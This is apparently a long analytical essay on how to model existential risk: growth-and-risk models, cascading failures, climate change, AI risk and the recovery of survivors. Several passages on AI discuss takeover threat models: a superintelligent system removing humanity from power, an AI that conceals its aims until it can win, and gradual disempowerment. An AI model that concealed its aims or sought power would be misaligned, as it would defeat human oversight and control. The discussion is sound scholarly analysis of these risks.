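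The halving rule also fails when strengthening one layer weakens another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of travel restrictions during a pandemic, which might slow research on a treatment. If the restrictions halved g but doubled e, they would achieve nothing. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of which regions could best withstand global catastrophes, similarly finds that isolation, self-sufficiency, good government and decentralisation all help but often conflict, and that a region may have to choose between withstanding the immediate impact and coping with the longer-term consequences. Australia does well in the widest range of scenarios, but even it would need continued trade.

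Some conditions weaken all the layers at once. If a breakdown in international cooperation made each layer 50% more likely to fail, the risk of extinction would rise by a factor of 3.4, even though the breakdown itself killed nobody. This partly answers Futerman's complaint about long causal chains. The analyst only has to estimate how much a trade war weakens each layer, rather than trace every step from the trade war to the last human death.

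An earlier disaster can do the same. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on a runway in Tenerife. A terrorist attack at another airport had sent extra planes there, and the congestion prevented controllers from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Similarly, two global catastrophes in quick succession might cause extinction when neither would have done so alone. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe these interactions but leave them out of their calculation, which keeps c, g and e fixed for the whole period. Showing how the defences change as a society grows richer and more dangerous requires a model that follows the society over time.

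### A risk rate that depends on technology

Thorstad had objected that Aschenbrenner's early growth model treated consumption as the source of danger. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) treat technology as the source instead. In their simplest version, the risk rate r depends only on the level of technology, A, which keeps rising. Adding up the risk rate over all future years gives the cumulative risk X, and the chance that humanity never suffers a man-made existential catastrophe is e^(−X).

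The same total can be added up by level of technology instead of by year:

X = ∫ r(A) × (1/speed) dA

The speed is how fast technology is advancing when it reaches level A, so 1/speed is the time people spend near that level. If technology advances twice as fast, people spend half as long at each dangerous level, and the cumulative risk halves. For example, 200 years at a risk of 0.1% per year leave an 82% chance of survival, while 100 years at the same risk leave 90%. If technology stopped advancing and the risk stayed at 0.1% per year, the chance of survival would fall below 1% within 5,000 years. On these assumptions, faster progress is safer even while the yearly risk is rising, provided technology eventually brings the risk close enough to zero.

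This version gives no reason to expect that it will. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore added a planner, who decides how much consumption people give up for safety. Let x be the share of possible consumption that they keep, so that actual consumption is C = xA. The risk rate is then

r = k × A^α × x^β

where k sets the overall level of risk. The exponent α measures how strongly technology raises the risk, and β measures how strongly sacrifices lower it. If β is 2, giving up a tenth of consumption cuts the risk by 19%. The model requires β to be larger than both α and 1. Because β exceeds α, a society that kept its consumption fixed and devoted all further growth to safety would become steadily safer.

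The planner values consumption by a standard formula from economics:

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ)

A higher γ means that extra consumption loses its value faster as people get richer. With γ at 1.5, doubling consumption from 2 to 4 adds 0.41 to u, but doubling it from 100 to 200 adds only 0.06. (At a consumption of 1, life is only just worth living.)

This is why the risk can rise and then fall. Early on, people are poor and an extra unit of consumption is worth a lot to them, so the planner gives up nothing for safety, and the risk grows along with technology. Later, people have less use for more consumption and a better future to lose, so the planner gives up more and more of it. If technology grows at a rate g and γ is above 1, the risk rate eventually falls each year by

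g × (β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1)

Economists call a rise and fall of this kind a Kuznets curve. It supplies the mechanism that Thorstad had found missing for the time of perils, and it works even if the planner cares little about the distant future. But if γ is 1 or less, people's desire for more consumption never falls enough. The risk then falls too slowly or levels off above zero, and catastrophe is certain in the long run.

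In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, technology grows by 2% a year, α is 1, β is 2 and γ is 1.5. The risk is about 0.1% a year today and peaks about 25 years from now, and the chance of long-term survival is 65%. They chose some of these values to make the graph clear, so the 65% is illustrative.

Risk falls slowly after the peak. With their values, the formula gives a decline of 0.4% a year, so the risk takes about 170 years to halve. More than nine-tenths of the remaining cumulative risk comes after the peak. Reaching the "safe" rate of 0.01% per century used in the earlier examples would take roughly 1,800 years. So humanity can have a good chance of long-term survival under a Kuznets curve even if risk falls far more slowly than the highest estimates of the value of reducing it require.

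### Does faster growth make people safer?

All the risk considered so far is state risk, which comes from living with dangerous technology, such as nuclear arsenals, and builds up with every year that people do so. Transition risk comes from developing new technology, as when a laboratory runs an experiment that nobody has tried before, and builds up with each advance. Bostrom drew this distinction in 2014. Whether faster technological development helps depends largely on which type of risk is involved.

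Trammell and Aschenbrenner included transition risk by multiplying the risk rate by the speed of development raised to the power ζ. If nobody adjusts safety policy, doubling the speed multiplies the cumulative risk by 2^(ζ−1). When ζ is 0, all the risk is state risk, and doubling the speed halves the total. When ζ is 1, each new technology carries a fixed danger whenever it arrives, so speed doesn't change the total. When ζ is 1.5, perhaps because hurried laboratories check less, doubling the speed raises the total by 41%.

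This result changes if a planner responds to the added danger. Once people are already making sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the values above. That limit is very generous, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that it depends on their model's assumption that one sacrifice protects against all the experiments under way at the time. Monitoring sewage for new pathogens works this way, but protective equipment doesn't, because every laboratory has to buy its own.

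In the revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, there can be a safest speed if running experiments faster raises the yearly risk more than proportionally, because faster growth then increases transition risk. That speed is above zero as long as there is any state risk.

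A small example shows why. Suppose the state risk is *a* per year and the transition risk is *b* × *s*² per year, where *s* is the speed of development. Each unit of technology takes 1/*s* years, so its cumulative risk is *a*/*s* + *bs*, which is smallest when *s* = √(*a*/*b*). If the state risk were a hundred times lower, the safest speed would be ten times lower, but it would stay above zero as long as there was any state risk.

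Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result concerns permanent changes in the growth of technology as a whole, so it doesn't support the newsletter's conclusion that pausing technology merely prolongs people's exposure to danger. A pause is temporary and usually covers one technology, and people can use the time to make that technology safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their argument is not a case against regulating risky technologies, and that favouring vaccines over the tools for engineering pathogens may do more good than speeding up or slowing down all research.

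*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models such a pause for an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models and safety research. Slowing development adds months of state risk and leaves transition risk unchanged, but safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both kinds of risk from every later model. Gan's scenario starts from the AI Futures Project's judgement that developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of losing control of it for good. The company can instead put all its computing power into safety first, then repeat the original path of development using a smaller share of a computing supply that has grown in the meantime. If safety research is only just productive enough for this plan to meet the regulator's limits on monthly risk and delay, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. This is not a forecast, because nobody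 has measured how productive safety research is, but it shows that a delay can greatly reduce risk if people learn quickly enough while they wait.

Much of the disagreement about speed therefore depends on whether safety improves with wealth and technology or with the passage of time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of the second case, in which the risk rate after t years is A/(1 + t)². If A grows like (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If A grows like (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Faster growth probably does bring better detectors and medicines sooner, but treaties, trust between rival states and experience with a new technology may still take about as long.

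### What a single planner leaves out

The planner in the growth model acts for everyone and always chooses the best policy. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 online discussion of Aschenbrenner's earlier model, Carl Shulman objected to this kind of assumption because a government that fears conquest may build dangerous weapons even if its citizens are rich. Wealth alone therefore does not necessarily make people cautious.

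Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, directly model competition among AI companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, companies race to build human-level AI even though they expect to lose by achieving it, which a single planner would not do. The speech on human extinction that the Australian Treasury published describes a similar problem among governments. Safer laboratories in one country protect every country, so each government is tempted to let others pay. Companies, meanwhile, profit from dangerous capabilities but earn little from defences that benefit their rivals.

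Governments may also adopt the best policy late. In the simulation above, the planner starts to act about 25 years from now. If governments instead did nothing for another 50 years and then followed the best policy, a rough calculation with the same constants gives a chance of survival of about 60%, down from 65%. With a 100-year delay, the chance is a little over 40%. Faster growth makes a delay of a fixed number of years more dangerous, because technology gets further before anyone responds, but it shortens the delay if governments wait until people reach a certain level of wealth.

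Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy could weaken or even reverse their result, but they think policy would have to fail badly and for a long time. Their model omits most of what systems researchers study. It represents all of society with two variables, A and x, and assumes that technology grows at a steady rate and never declines. It has no tipping points, and failures cannot spread from one country to another.

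### A risk rate from a stability landscape

Modelling a system as a ball in a valley can provide both the missing tipping point and a risk rate. In 1940 the physicist Hendrik Kramers worked out how often random jolts push a particle over an energy barrier. The same mathematics applies to any system that settles towards the bottom of a valley while many small shocks disturb it. The example below illustrates the mechanism and is not an estimate for humanity.

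Let x now stand for the ball's position, and let the height of the landscape be

V = x⁴/4 − x²/2

This curve has two valleys, at x = −1 and x = 1, both with a height of −0.25. The ridge between them is at x = 0 and has a height of 0, so the barrier ΔV is 0.25. The ball rolls downhill at a speed equal to the slope, while random noise with variance σ² per unit of time shakes it. When the barrier is high compared with the noise, the rate at which the ball escapes from its valley is approximately

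r = [√(V″(a) × |V″(b)|)/2π] × e^(−2ΔV/σ²)

V″ is the curvature of the landscape, a is the bottom of the ball's valley and b is the top of the ridge. The curvature is 2 at a and −1 at b, so the part in square brackets is about 0.225. With a noise variance of 0.1, the exponential factor is e^(−5), or 0.0067. The ball therefore escapes about once every 660 units of time.

If the barrier falls from 0.25 to 0.15, the exponential factor becomes e^(−3), or 0.050, which is about 7.4 times as large. The curvatures also change, so the full rate rises a little less, by a factor of about 6.6 if the landscape tilts so that the ball's valley becomes shallower. A barrier that is 40% lower therefore makes escape more than six times as likely in any short period, even if the shocks are no stronger. Stronger shocks could have the same effect, since raising the noise variance from 0.1 to about 0.17 at the old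 barrier also gives an exponential factor of e^(−3).

A survival-focused analyst can put this r directly into the survival formula, while a systems researcher can study what lowers the barrier, such as shrinking food stocks or closer financial links. If the barrier changes slowly compared with the time the ball takes to settle, r changes with it from decade to decade.

The illustration also shows how little warning people might get. Schweitzer (2026), in *Resilience*, calls a system's normal phase "metastable" because it can last a long time without being permanently safe. He describes critical slowing down, a warning sign that ecologists look for, in which a system takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances. In the tilted landscape, recovery takes only about a fifth longer, while the escape rate has risen more than sixfold. Someone measuring recovery times in noisy data could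 easily miss the slowdown.

The formula assumes a steady stream of small, independent shocks. But nuclear wars and pandemics are rare and large, and a single one could throw the ball over the ridge. The risk would then depend more on how often such shocks occur and how far away the ridge is, and much less on the ridge's height. Schweitzer also distinguishes shocks from outside, such as earthquakes, from failures that a system produces itself, as when one overloaded power line causes others to fail. The formula suits outside shocks better because its noise level is fixed.

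Escape from a valley does not necessarily mean extinction, because the second valley might represent a poorer world from which people could later return. Markov models of collapse and recovery allow for that return. Nobody has measured the height of the barrier for a whole society, and because the result depends exponentially on that height, even a modest error would change the result severalfold.

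### The core and the periphery

Futerman passed on a suggestion from Sandberg, one of the three researchers behind defence in depth, to use complex models for the densely connected core of the network of risks and hazard-by-hazard models for its far edge. Sandberg placed a middle zone between them, with fewer connections than the core, where it makes sense to study how particular hazards combine.

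Asteroids seem to belong at the far edge, because changes to financial or political institutions don't affect how often large ones hit the Earth. A war that interrupts solar geoengineering belongs in the middle, where a model of two interacting hazards may be enough. Food, finance and international politics are in the core. Futerman thought that where people place most of the risk probably depends more on their basic assumptions than on anything else.

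But one hazard can involve both the edge of the network and its core. An asteroid starts at the edge, so astronomers can estimate c from counts of asteroids and their orbits. Whether anyone survives the harvest failures after an impact depends on food stocks, trade and government, so estimating e requires a model of the core. The same is true of a volcanic or nuclear winter. An analyst can use a simple model for the first factor and a complex one for the last, but the core then affects the estimate for almost every hazard on the list.

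## Do single events or interacting failures carry most of the risk?

In *The Precipice*, Ord argued that humanity is more likely to suffer an existential catastrophe from one disaster than from two or more at once, because each disaster is rare and two seldom coincide. If Ord is right, analysts can study each threat separately and miss little of the risk. Systems researchers answer that disasters share causes and trigger one another, so they coincide more often than they would if they were independent.

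### How often two disasters coincide

Suppose that a nuclear war and a severe pandemic each have a 10% chance of happening this century. If they are independent, the chance of both is 1%. If a war would raise the chance of the pandemic to 50%, perhaps by destroying hospitals and driving people into crowded camps, the chance of both is 5%.

People might survive both disasters, so these figures don't show how dangerous the combination is. If the disasters are independent, there is an 18% chance that exactly one happens, and the pair adds more existential risk than the lone disasters only if it is more than 18 times as likely as a single disaster to end in existential catastrophe. If they are linked and the pandemic's overall chance is still 10%, the chance of exactly one falls to 10%, and the pair needs to be only a little more than twice as likely as a single disaster to end that way.

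Combining disasters can multiply the risk more when each is less deadly on its own. If a lone disaster has a 1 in 10 chance of ending in existential catastrophe, no combination can be 18 times as deadly, because the probability would exceed one. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, a combination could be hundreds of times as deadly. Interactions therefore matter most for hazards that people would almost certainly survive in good times, and hardly at all for a hazard that would kill everyone in any conditions.

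Independent disasters are less of a worry than the 1% suggests, because they may strike too far apart to overlap. Suppose each disaster leaves the world weakened for ten years. Two independent disasters that strike at random times in the same century have only a 19% chance of falling within ten years of each other, so the chance that both occur and overlap is about 0.2%. When one disaster triggers another, however, the second will usually follow soon after the first.

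Ord's argument is also much stronger for rare disasters than for common ones. With ten independent hazards that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of striking this century, the chance that exactly one strikes is about 1%, and the chance that two or more strike is over 200 times smaller. If each has a 10% chance instead, the chance of exactly one is 39% and the chance of two or more is 26%, even though none affects the others. Giant asteroids are like the rare hazards, while wars, droughts and financial crashes are more like the common ones.

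Part of the disagreement is about how to classify disasters. Ord would count a nuclear war that led to a famine under nuclear war, while a systems researcher might count it as two linked failures. We can avoid this problem by asking whether the same disaster would have ruined humanity's prospects if it had struck a world with ample food reserves, competent governments and no other crisis. If the answer is usually yes, single events carry most of the risk.

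### A network of 50 global risks

In *Failure dynamics of the global risk network*, Szymanski, Lin and colleagues (2013) tested statistically whether global risks trigger one another. They took 50 risks from the World Economic Forum's 2013 report, including water crises, cyberattacks, corruption and rising greenhouse gas emissions. More than 1,000 experts had scored how likely each risk was to occur within ten years and identified pairs that influence each other. The researchers linked two risks if at least one expert had paired them, giving 515 links, or about 20 per risk. They then searched news reports, academic articles and Wikipedia to decide which risks were active in each month from 2000 to 2012.

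They compare their model to house fires in a city. Some houses catch fire by themselves, others catch fire from a burning neighbour, and the owners of a burnt house rebuild it at the same speed whatever happens next door. If *n* of the risks linked to an inactive risk stay active for a decade, the chance that it becomes active in that time is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(α + βn)

Here p is the experts' average score, rescaled from 0 to 1. The constant α controls how readily risks arise on their own, and β controls how readily they spread. The values α = 0.365 and β = 0.14 fit the history best. A risk with a p of 0.5 therefore has a 22% chance of arising within a decade if none of its neighbours is active, and a 52% chance if five are.

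Szymanski and colleagues also fitted a version with no contagion (β = 0). The recorded history is about 90 times as probable under the network version, a larger improvement than one extra constant would be likely to produce by chance. The best value of α was 0.91 without contagion and 0.365 with it, which implies that very roughly 60% of the pressure on inactive risks in the network version comes from failures elsewhere.

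In long simulations of the network, about 14 of the 50 risks were active at any time. Severe income disparity was active 90% of the time and was also the risk most likely to set off others. The researchers then switched off all spontaneous failures and started a cascade from a single risk. For each of five highly contagious starting risks, the cascade had more than a 1% chance of lasting over 800 years. This result describes the model's behavior more than it forecasts real events, because constants fitted to 13 years of history can't be expected to hold for 800.

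The study is evidence against treating risks as independent, but weaker evidence than the factor of 90 suggests. The experts gave their opinions at the end of the period the researchers used to test the model. They may have linked the risks to banks, public finances and employment because they had just watched all three fail together. A shared cause can also look like contagion, as when one financial crash strains several parts of the economy at once. Shared causes are still a reason to reject independence, but cutting the links between risks would do little to address those causes.

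Ord could also find some support in the rankings by Szymanski and colleagues. When they ranked the risks by how many others each would set off, the top five differed only in fifth place from a ranking by the experts' likelihood scores alone. The network therefore added little for someone choosing which risks to work on.

None of the 50 risks is extinction, and the model doesn't measure severity. It counts a food crisis as either active or inactive, whether the crisis raises prices or kills a tenth of humanity. A stronger test would fix the model's links and constants, then use them to predict which risks became active after 2012. If the network version predicted the order and timing of new failures much better than the version without links, the case for contagion would no longer depend on hindsight. Testing whether interactions raise existential risk would also require data on how the damage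 grows when several failures coincide.

### Small eruptions in bad places

In *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions* (2021), Lara Mani, Asaf Tzachor and Paul Cole identified seven "pinch points" where active volcanoes stand close to vital infrastructure. These include Taiwan, with its chip factories, and the Strait of Malacca, one of the world's busiest shipping lanes. They argued that moderate eruptions in such places deserve as much attention as the giant eruptions researchers usually focus on, partly because moderate eruptions are much more common.

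Their best evidence is a comparison of two eruptions. In 2010, ash from Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland closed much of Europe's airspace and cost the world economy about $5 billion. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines was around 100 times larger but did less than a fifth as much economic damage, largely because it happened far from vital infrastructure.

This is a clear case of amplification, but $5 billion was less than 0.01% of world output in 2010, and air traffic recovered within weeks. To show that a moderate eruption could cause a global catastrophe, researchers would need evidence that losses grow faster than the disruption does. For example, they could examine whether closing a strait for six months would cost far more than six times as much as closing it for one. If ships took other routes and factories found new suppliers, the cost per month would fall, which would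 favour a focus on giant eruptions.

### Double catastrophes

Some disasters might be worse together because one removes a protection against the other. Seth Baum describes a "double catastrophe" in which a society relies on solar geoengineering to hold temperatures down until a pandemic or a war destroys its ability to continue. The rapid warming that follows, called termination shock, hits people who are already struggling to survive and might turn a collapse into an extinction.

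According to SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?*, rapid warming would follow only if a large solar geoengineering programme ended suddenly and nobody restarted it within a year or two. Parker and Irvine (2018) argued that termination shock is therefore much less likely than researchers had assumed. If a few powerful countries ran the programme together and kept spare equipment, only the most extreme catastrophes could stop it permanently.

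A large nuclear war might be extreme enough, but it would also cool the planet. Futerman, Robock, MacCracken and others (2022) discussed this combination in *Nuclear Winter and SRM (including termination shock)*, on a mailing list for geoengineering researchers. In one hypothetical example, geoengineering was offsetting 3°C of warming when a nuclear winter brought 7°C of cooling.

By a crude estimate that ignores the slow response of the oceans, the war might leave farmers in a world without geoengineering 7°C below the warmer climate they have adapted to. They would return to that climate when the soot clears. In the geoengineered world, the loss of geoengineering would offset part of the cooling, so farmers would end up only 4°C below the climate they know. But after the soot clears, they would face 3°C of warming that they have never experienced. One participant called the combination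 "better" at first than nuclear winter alone, but "worse" later if nobody can restart the geoengineering. Up to half of the reflective particles might also remain for eight months, dimming the sunlight further just as the soot arrives.

Futerman (2022) then made a rough calculation for a smaller war that put 5 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere. The result was evidence against the double catastrophe, but Futerman described the model as about the simplest possible and asked others to look for mistakes. Though weak, this evidence gives some reason to doubt that two interacting hazards must be worse than one.

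Other participants thought the question hardly mattered. Alan Robock, who studies nuclear winter, expected the war's effects to be orders of magnitude worse than those of a termination shock. Another researcher asked what decision could depend on whether 6 billion or 6.5 billion people died. But the question matters to someone who shares Parfit's view of extinction, because a second shock that killed all the survivors would be much worse than the war alone. Geoengineering might improve the survivors' chances if most of the danger lies in the first few hungry years, but reduce them if it lies in the decades of rebuilding.

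Researchers could investigate this by simulating nuclear winter and the termination of geoengineering together in a climate model and feeding the results into crop models. If total food production over 20 years were lower than after the same war without geoengineering, that would support Baum's worry. If it were about the same or higher, analysts could treat nuclear war alone as the main danger.

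### Climate change as a test case

The two approaches differ more on climate change than on any other hazard. Ord reached his estimate of 1 in 1,000 for climate change largely by looking for direct ways warming could ruin humanity, such as making the planet too hot to live on. The climate scientists Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber estimated in 2010 that some regions would become uninhabitable at about 7°C of warming, and the places where most people now live at 11°C or 12°C. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill reasoned similarly about farming and found it hard to see how even 7°C to 10°C of warming could cause civilisation to collapse.

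John Halstead, who wrote a book-length report on climate change for effective altruists, also considered indirect effects and concluded that warming would not make any of the larger threats, such as war between great powers, much more likely. For food, Halstead compared studies that put losses for major crops at up to about 20% with 5°C of warming against forecasts that other improvements would raise yields by 25% to 150% by 2050. Even the worst combination of these figures, a 25% gain followed by a 20% loss, would leave yields where they are now.

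Average crop yields don't fully show the risk of famine, however. They could stay the same while droughts and heatwaves became more likely to hit several exporting countries in the same year. Famine depends on the worst years, and on whether governments respond by sharing food or banning exports.

In "Climate Endgame" (2022), Luke Kemp and ten colleagues argued that researchers had neglected how food shortages, extreme weather, conflict and disease could combine and reinforce one another until many systems failed together. They also worried that warming would leave societies less able to recover from other disasters. Chi Xu, a co-author, pointed out that by 2070 extreme heat could affect two nuclear powers and seven laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens. "Climate Endgame" is mainly a research agenda, so it does not estimate the probability of any of these outcomes.

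Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr and Justin Ritchie replied in the same journal that researchers should neither understate nor overstate catastrophic climate risks. They argued that climate research already focused too much on extreme scenarios, especially ones with implausibly high emissions. Kemp and colleagues answered that catastrophic risks were still neglected, plausible and safe to study. They had also stressed that high warming does not require the highest emissions, because the climate may be more sensitive to greenhouse gases than the central estimates suggest. Much of this exchange was about how hot the world might get. It did little to settle whether moderate warming could set off a chain of failures in food, finance and politics, the question on which systems researchers differ most from Ord.

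Ord's own figures suggest that small indirect effects could matter. If warming made an existential catastrophe from nuclear war a fifth more likely, it would add 1 in 5,000 to the total risk, much less than Ord's estimate for climate change itself. But if it made an existential catastrophe from AI just 1% more likely, raising the probability from 10% to 10.1%, it would add 1 in 1,000, as much as Ord's whole estimate for climate change. Nobody can measure an effect this small, and warming might instead reduce the risk from AI, for instance if the cost of adapting to warming slowed the race to build AI. So even if Halstead is right that climate change is not a major cause of any larger threat, its indirect effects could still exceed its direct ones.

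The next time harvests fail in several major exporting countries at once, researchers could learn more from the response than from the size of the losses. The response would support Halstead's view if traders, governments and farmers made up most of the shortfall, as they eventually did after 2008, and deaths rose no faster than crop losses. It would support Kemp's if export bans, failed states and wars made deaths rise much faster. Researchers would need to see the same pattern across several shocks of different sizes, since one bad year could reflect one badly run government.

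### Decisive and accumulative risks from AI

AI is a harder test because some routes to catastrophe hardly depend on the state of society. A superintelligent system with the goal and ability to remove humanity from power might succeed whether or not people trusted their institutions. This fits Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event", which excludes combinations of events that are merely bad in sum.

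Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the single-event view the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions caused by AI gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Both can end with a dramatic event, but under the accumulative hypothesis more has already gone wrong by then, so a smaller event can cause the collapse.

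Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Forged videos and personalised propaganda have destroyed people's trust in what they see. Household devices are easy to hack, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots begin, and people no longer believe the officials trying to restore order. Governments cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

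The sequence shows how a cyberattack could do far more damage to a divided society than to a healthy one, but gives much less reason to think the damage would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out, and replies that today's world is much more connected, as the global spread of COVID-19 showed. That is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread widely, but it doesn't show that survivors could not rebuild. COVID-19 disrupted nearly every country, and most of their economies recovered within a few years. Grey and Segerie (2025) take accumulative risks from AI seriously, but in *The AI Risk Spectrum* they note an argument that the probability of a collapse without recovery is extremely low.

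*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, avoids this difficulty because its catastrophe does not involve a collapse. It observes that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems gradually take over these roles, institutions can do well without most people and lose much of their reason to look after them. Competition makes it hard to hold back, since a firm or country that keeps humans in charge may fall behind one that doesn't.

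Changes in one area could also weaken the remedies in another. People who have lost their economic power might try to regain influence through politics, but by then the companies that profit from AI may influence the government more than voters do. Humans could permanently lose control over their future this way without any AI system planning it. Grey and Segerie count permanent disempowerment among existential risks even if everyone survives. Someone who counts only extinction would disagree, unless powerless people eventually lost the resources they needed to live.

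One objection is that people would notice they were losing control and use AI to defend themselves. If AI systems did what their users wanted, ordinary people could have advisers as capable as any company's. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that good advice is little use to someone with no bargaining power. States that live on oil revenue are a rough comparison, since many of their rulers depend little on taxpayers and often ignore them. But decline is not inevitable even there. Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong institutions.

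The other common objection is that accumulation is too vague to study. Almost any bad news about AI, from a forged video to a round of redundancies, can count as a step towards catastrophe. Kasirzadeh replies that complexity is a reason to monitor the interactions more closely, and calls for simulations and early warning signs, but does not set the critical thresholds that monitors would need. At present, therefore, good news cannot refute the hypothesis. Decisive scenarios are also hard to refute, because an AI system that concealed its aims until it could win would leave little evidence beforehand.

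Researchers could test the hypothesis of a gradual collapse by tracking how societies recover from cyberattacks, automated market crashes and waves of false information. If incidents of similar size did more damage each time and took longer to repair, resilience would be falling. If organisations learned from each attack and recovered faster, the hypothesis would look weaker, however many incidents there were.

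The most useful evidence about gradual disempowerment would be whether people can still take back control. Governments and companies sometimes reverse decisions to automate a task. Kulveit's argument would be much weaker if they could do so at a modest cost even where AI did most of the work, and if policy still followed what voters wanted as workers' share of income fell. The argument would be stronger if reversals became rare because they were too expensive for anyone to make.

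Evidence for the decisive hypothesis would come mainly from testing AI systems. If tests showed that a system would try to seize power when it had the chance, and could defeat well-run defences, the state of the wider society would matter much less. If such systems succeeded only where developers had skipped precautions to win a race, or where rival governments had refused to share warnings, even a sudden takeover would depend on failures that had built up over years.

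## Is extinction the only outcome that lasts?

People can rebuild after a collapse or overthrow a dictator, but humanity cannot recover from extinction. Many survival-focused researchers therefore treat extinction as the one disaster that would still matter in a million years. They expect the effects of most other events to "wash out", because later events undo them or because the same thing would have happened anyway.

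Suppose a country bans factory farming. The ban stops making a difference if a later government repeals it, or once the country would have passed the same ban without today's campaigners. If there is a 1% chance each year that one of these happens, the ban matters for 100 years on average, and the chance that it still matters after 1,000 years is about 1 in 23,000. If the yearly chance were one in a million, the ban would almost certainly still matter after 1,000 years.

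### Tarsney's model

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney uses this idea to compare two ways of spending $1 million. One is to fund health programmes in poor countries, which would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. The other is to make human extinction slightly less likely over the next 1,000 years.

Tarsney then asks how long the second benefit would last. From the year 1000 onwards, counting from today, "nullifying events" happen at a constant rate r. Some are catastrophes that would destroy civilisation even if today's spending had saved it. Others are the opposite, such as a new intelligent species that builds a civilisation after humans have died out. After the first event of either kind, it no longer matters whether humanity survived the first 1,000 years. If people never settle space, the value of the spending is

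p × v × ∫ e^(−rt) dt ≈ p × v/r

Here p is the increase in the chance of survival, v is the value of one year of civilisation, and e^(−rt) is the chance that no nullifying event happens within t years. The shorter form works when 1/r, the average wait for such an event, is much less than the 500 million years that Tarsney assumes the Earth will stay habitable.

Tarsney chose cautious figures. He assumes that if all of humanity worked only on survival for 1,000 years, the chance of success would rise by just one percentage point, and that $1 million buys its share of that labour. This makes p about 2 in 100 trillion. He also assumes that civilisation produces 6 billion years of healthy life per year, roughly the current rate. With one nullifying event per 1,000 years on average, the spending is worth about 0.12 years of healthy life, far less than the 10,000 from health programmes. It beats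 them only if such events happen less often than about once in 83 million years.

That condition is very demanding, but it depends heavily on the other figures. If $1 million bought a one-in-ten-billion increase in the chance of survival, and future civilisation produced a hundred times as much value per year, a nullifying event about every 170 years would be rare enough.

Space settlement also relaxes the condition. If people spread outwards at a tenth of the speed of light, value grows roughly as in Thorstad's cubic case, so a difference that lasts longer also affects a much larger civilisation. With Tarsney's cautious value for p, reducing extinction risk is then the better option if nullifying events happen less often than about once every 7,400 years. Over some ranges, making these events ten times rarer makes spending on reducing extinction risk ten thousand times more valuable.

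Nobody knows r, and Tarsney shows that this uncertainty strengthens the case for spending on the distant future. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that people settle space and, if they do, a 1 in 1,000 chance that nullifying events happen no more than once in a million years. Spending on survival is then worth at least 47 times as much as the health programmes. But nearly all of that value comes from a 1 in 1,000,000 possibility, and Tarsney thinks people can reasonably hesitate to stake so much on such small probabilities.

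The model applies to any lasting difference, so it doesn't by itself make extinction special. Tarsney suggests that r is probably higher for reforms of values and institutions, because people can undo them easily or achieve them later anyway. This is a judgement about how societies change, and modelling collapse requires the same kind of judgement.

### Would survivors rebuild?

Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, sort possible futures into four broad types, in which civilisation stays roughly as it is, suffers a catastrophe, changes radically through new technology, or spreads into space. They point out that someone who wants to maximise welfare over all time might prioritise preventing extinction, or preventing any catastrophe that permanently ends advanced civilisation. The choice depends on what happens after a collapse, and they found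 that earlier writers had mostly argued about priorities without careful empirical study of these paths.

Parfit assumed that a few survivors could rebuild within centuries. Luisa Rodriguez may have spent more time checking this than any other researcher, according to 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*. She examined three hypothetical catastrophes and judged how likely each was to lead to extinction within about a generation.

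| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage and a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage and a worse nuclear winter | Fairly unlikely |

Rodriguez expects survivors to have a "grace period" in which they can live on stored food and other leftover goods while they learn to farm and fish. In the mildest case, this period lasts one to ten years. Her best guess is that the number of survivors would have to fall to between 80,000 and 8,000 before extinction became more likely than not. A population needs perhaps 100 to 1,000 people to stay genetically healthy, though a smaller one might survive. The world's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from a group of about 350 people who lived 600 to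 800 years ago.

Rodriguez's most important argument is that survivors would live in many separate groups. If 8 million people survived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would die out is 0.99 to the power of 800, or about 1 in 3,000. This assumes the groups' fates are independent, which she acknowledges is a strong assumption. A few dangers that affect every group matter much more than many local ones. If there were also a 1 in 20 chance of some condition that no group could survive, the chance of extinction would be at least 5%, about 150 times as high.

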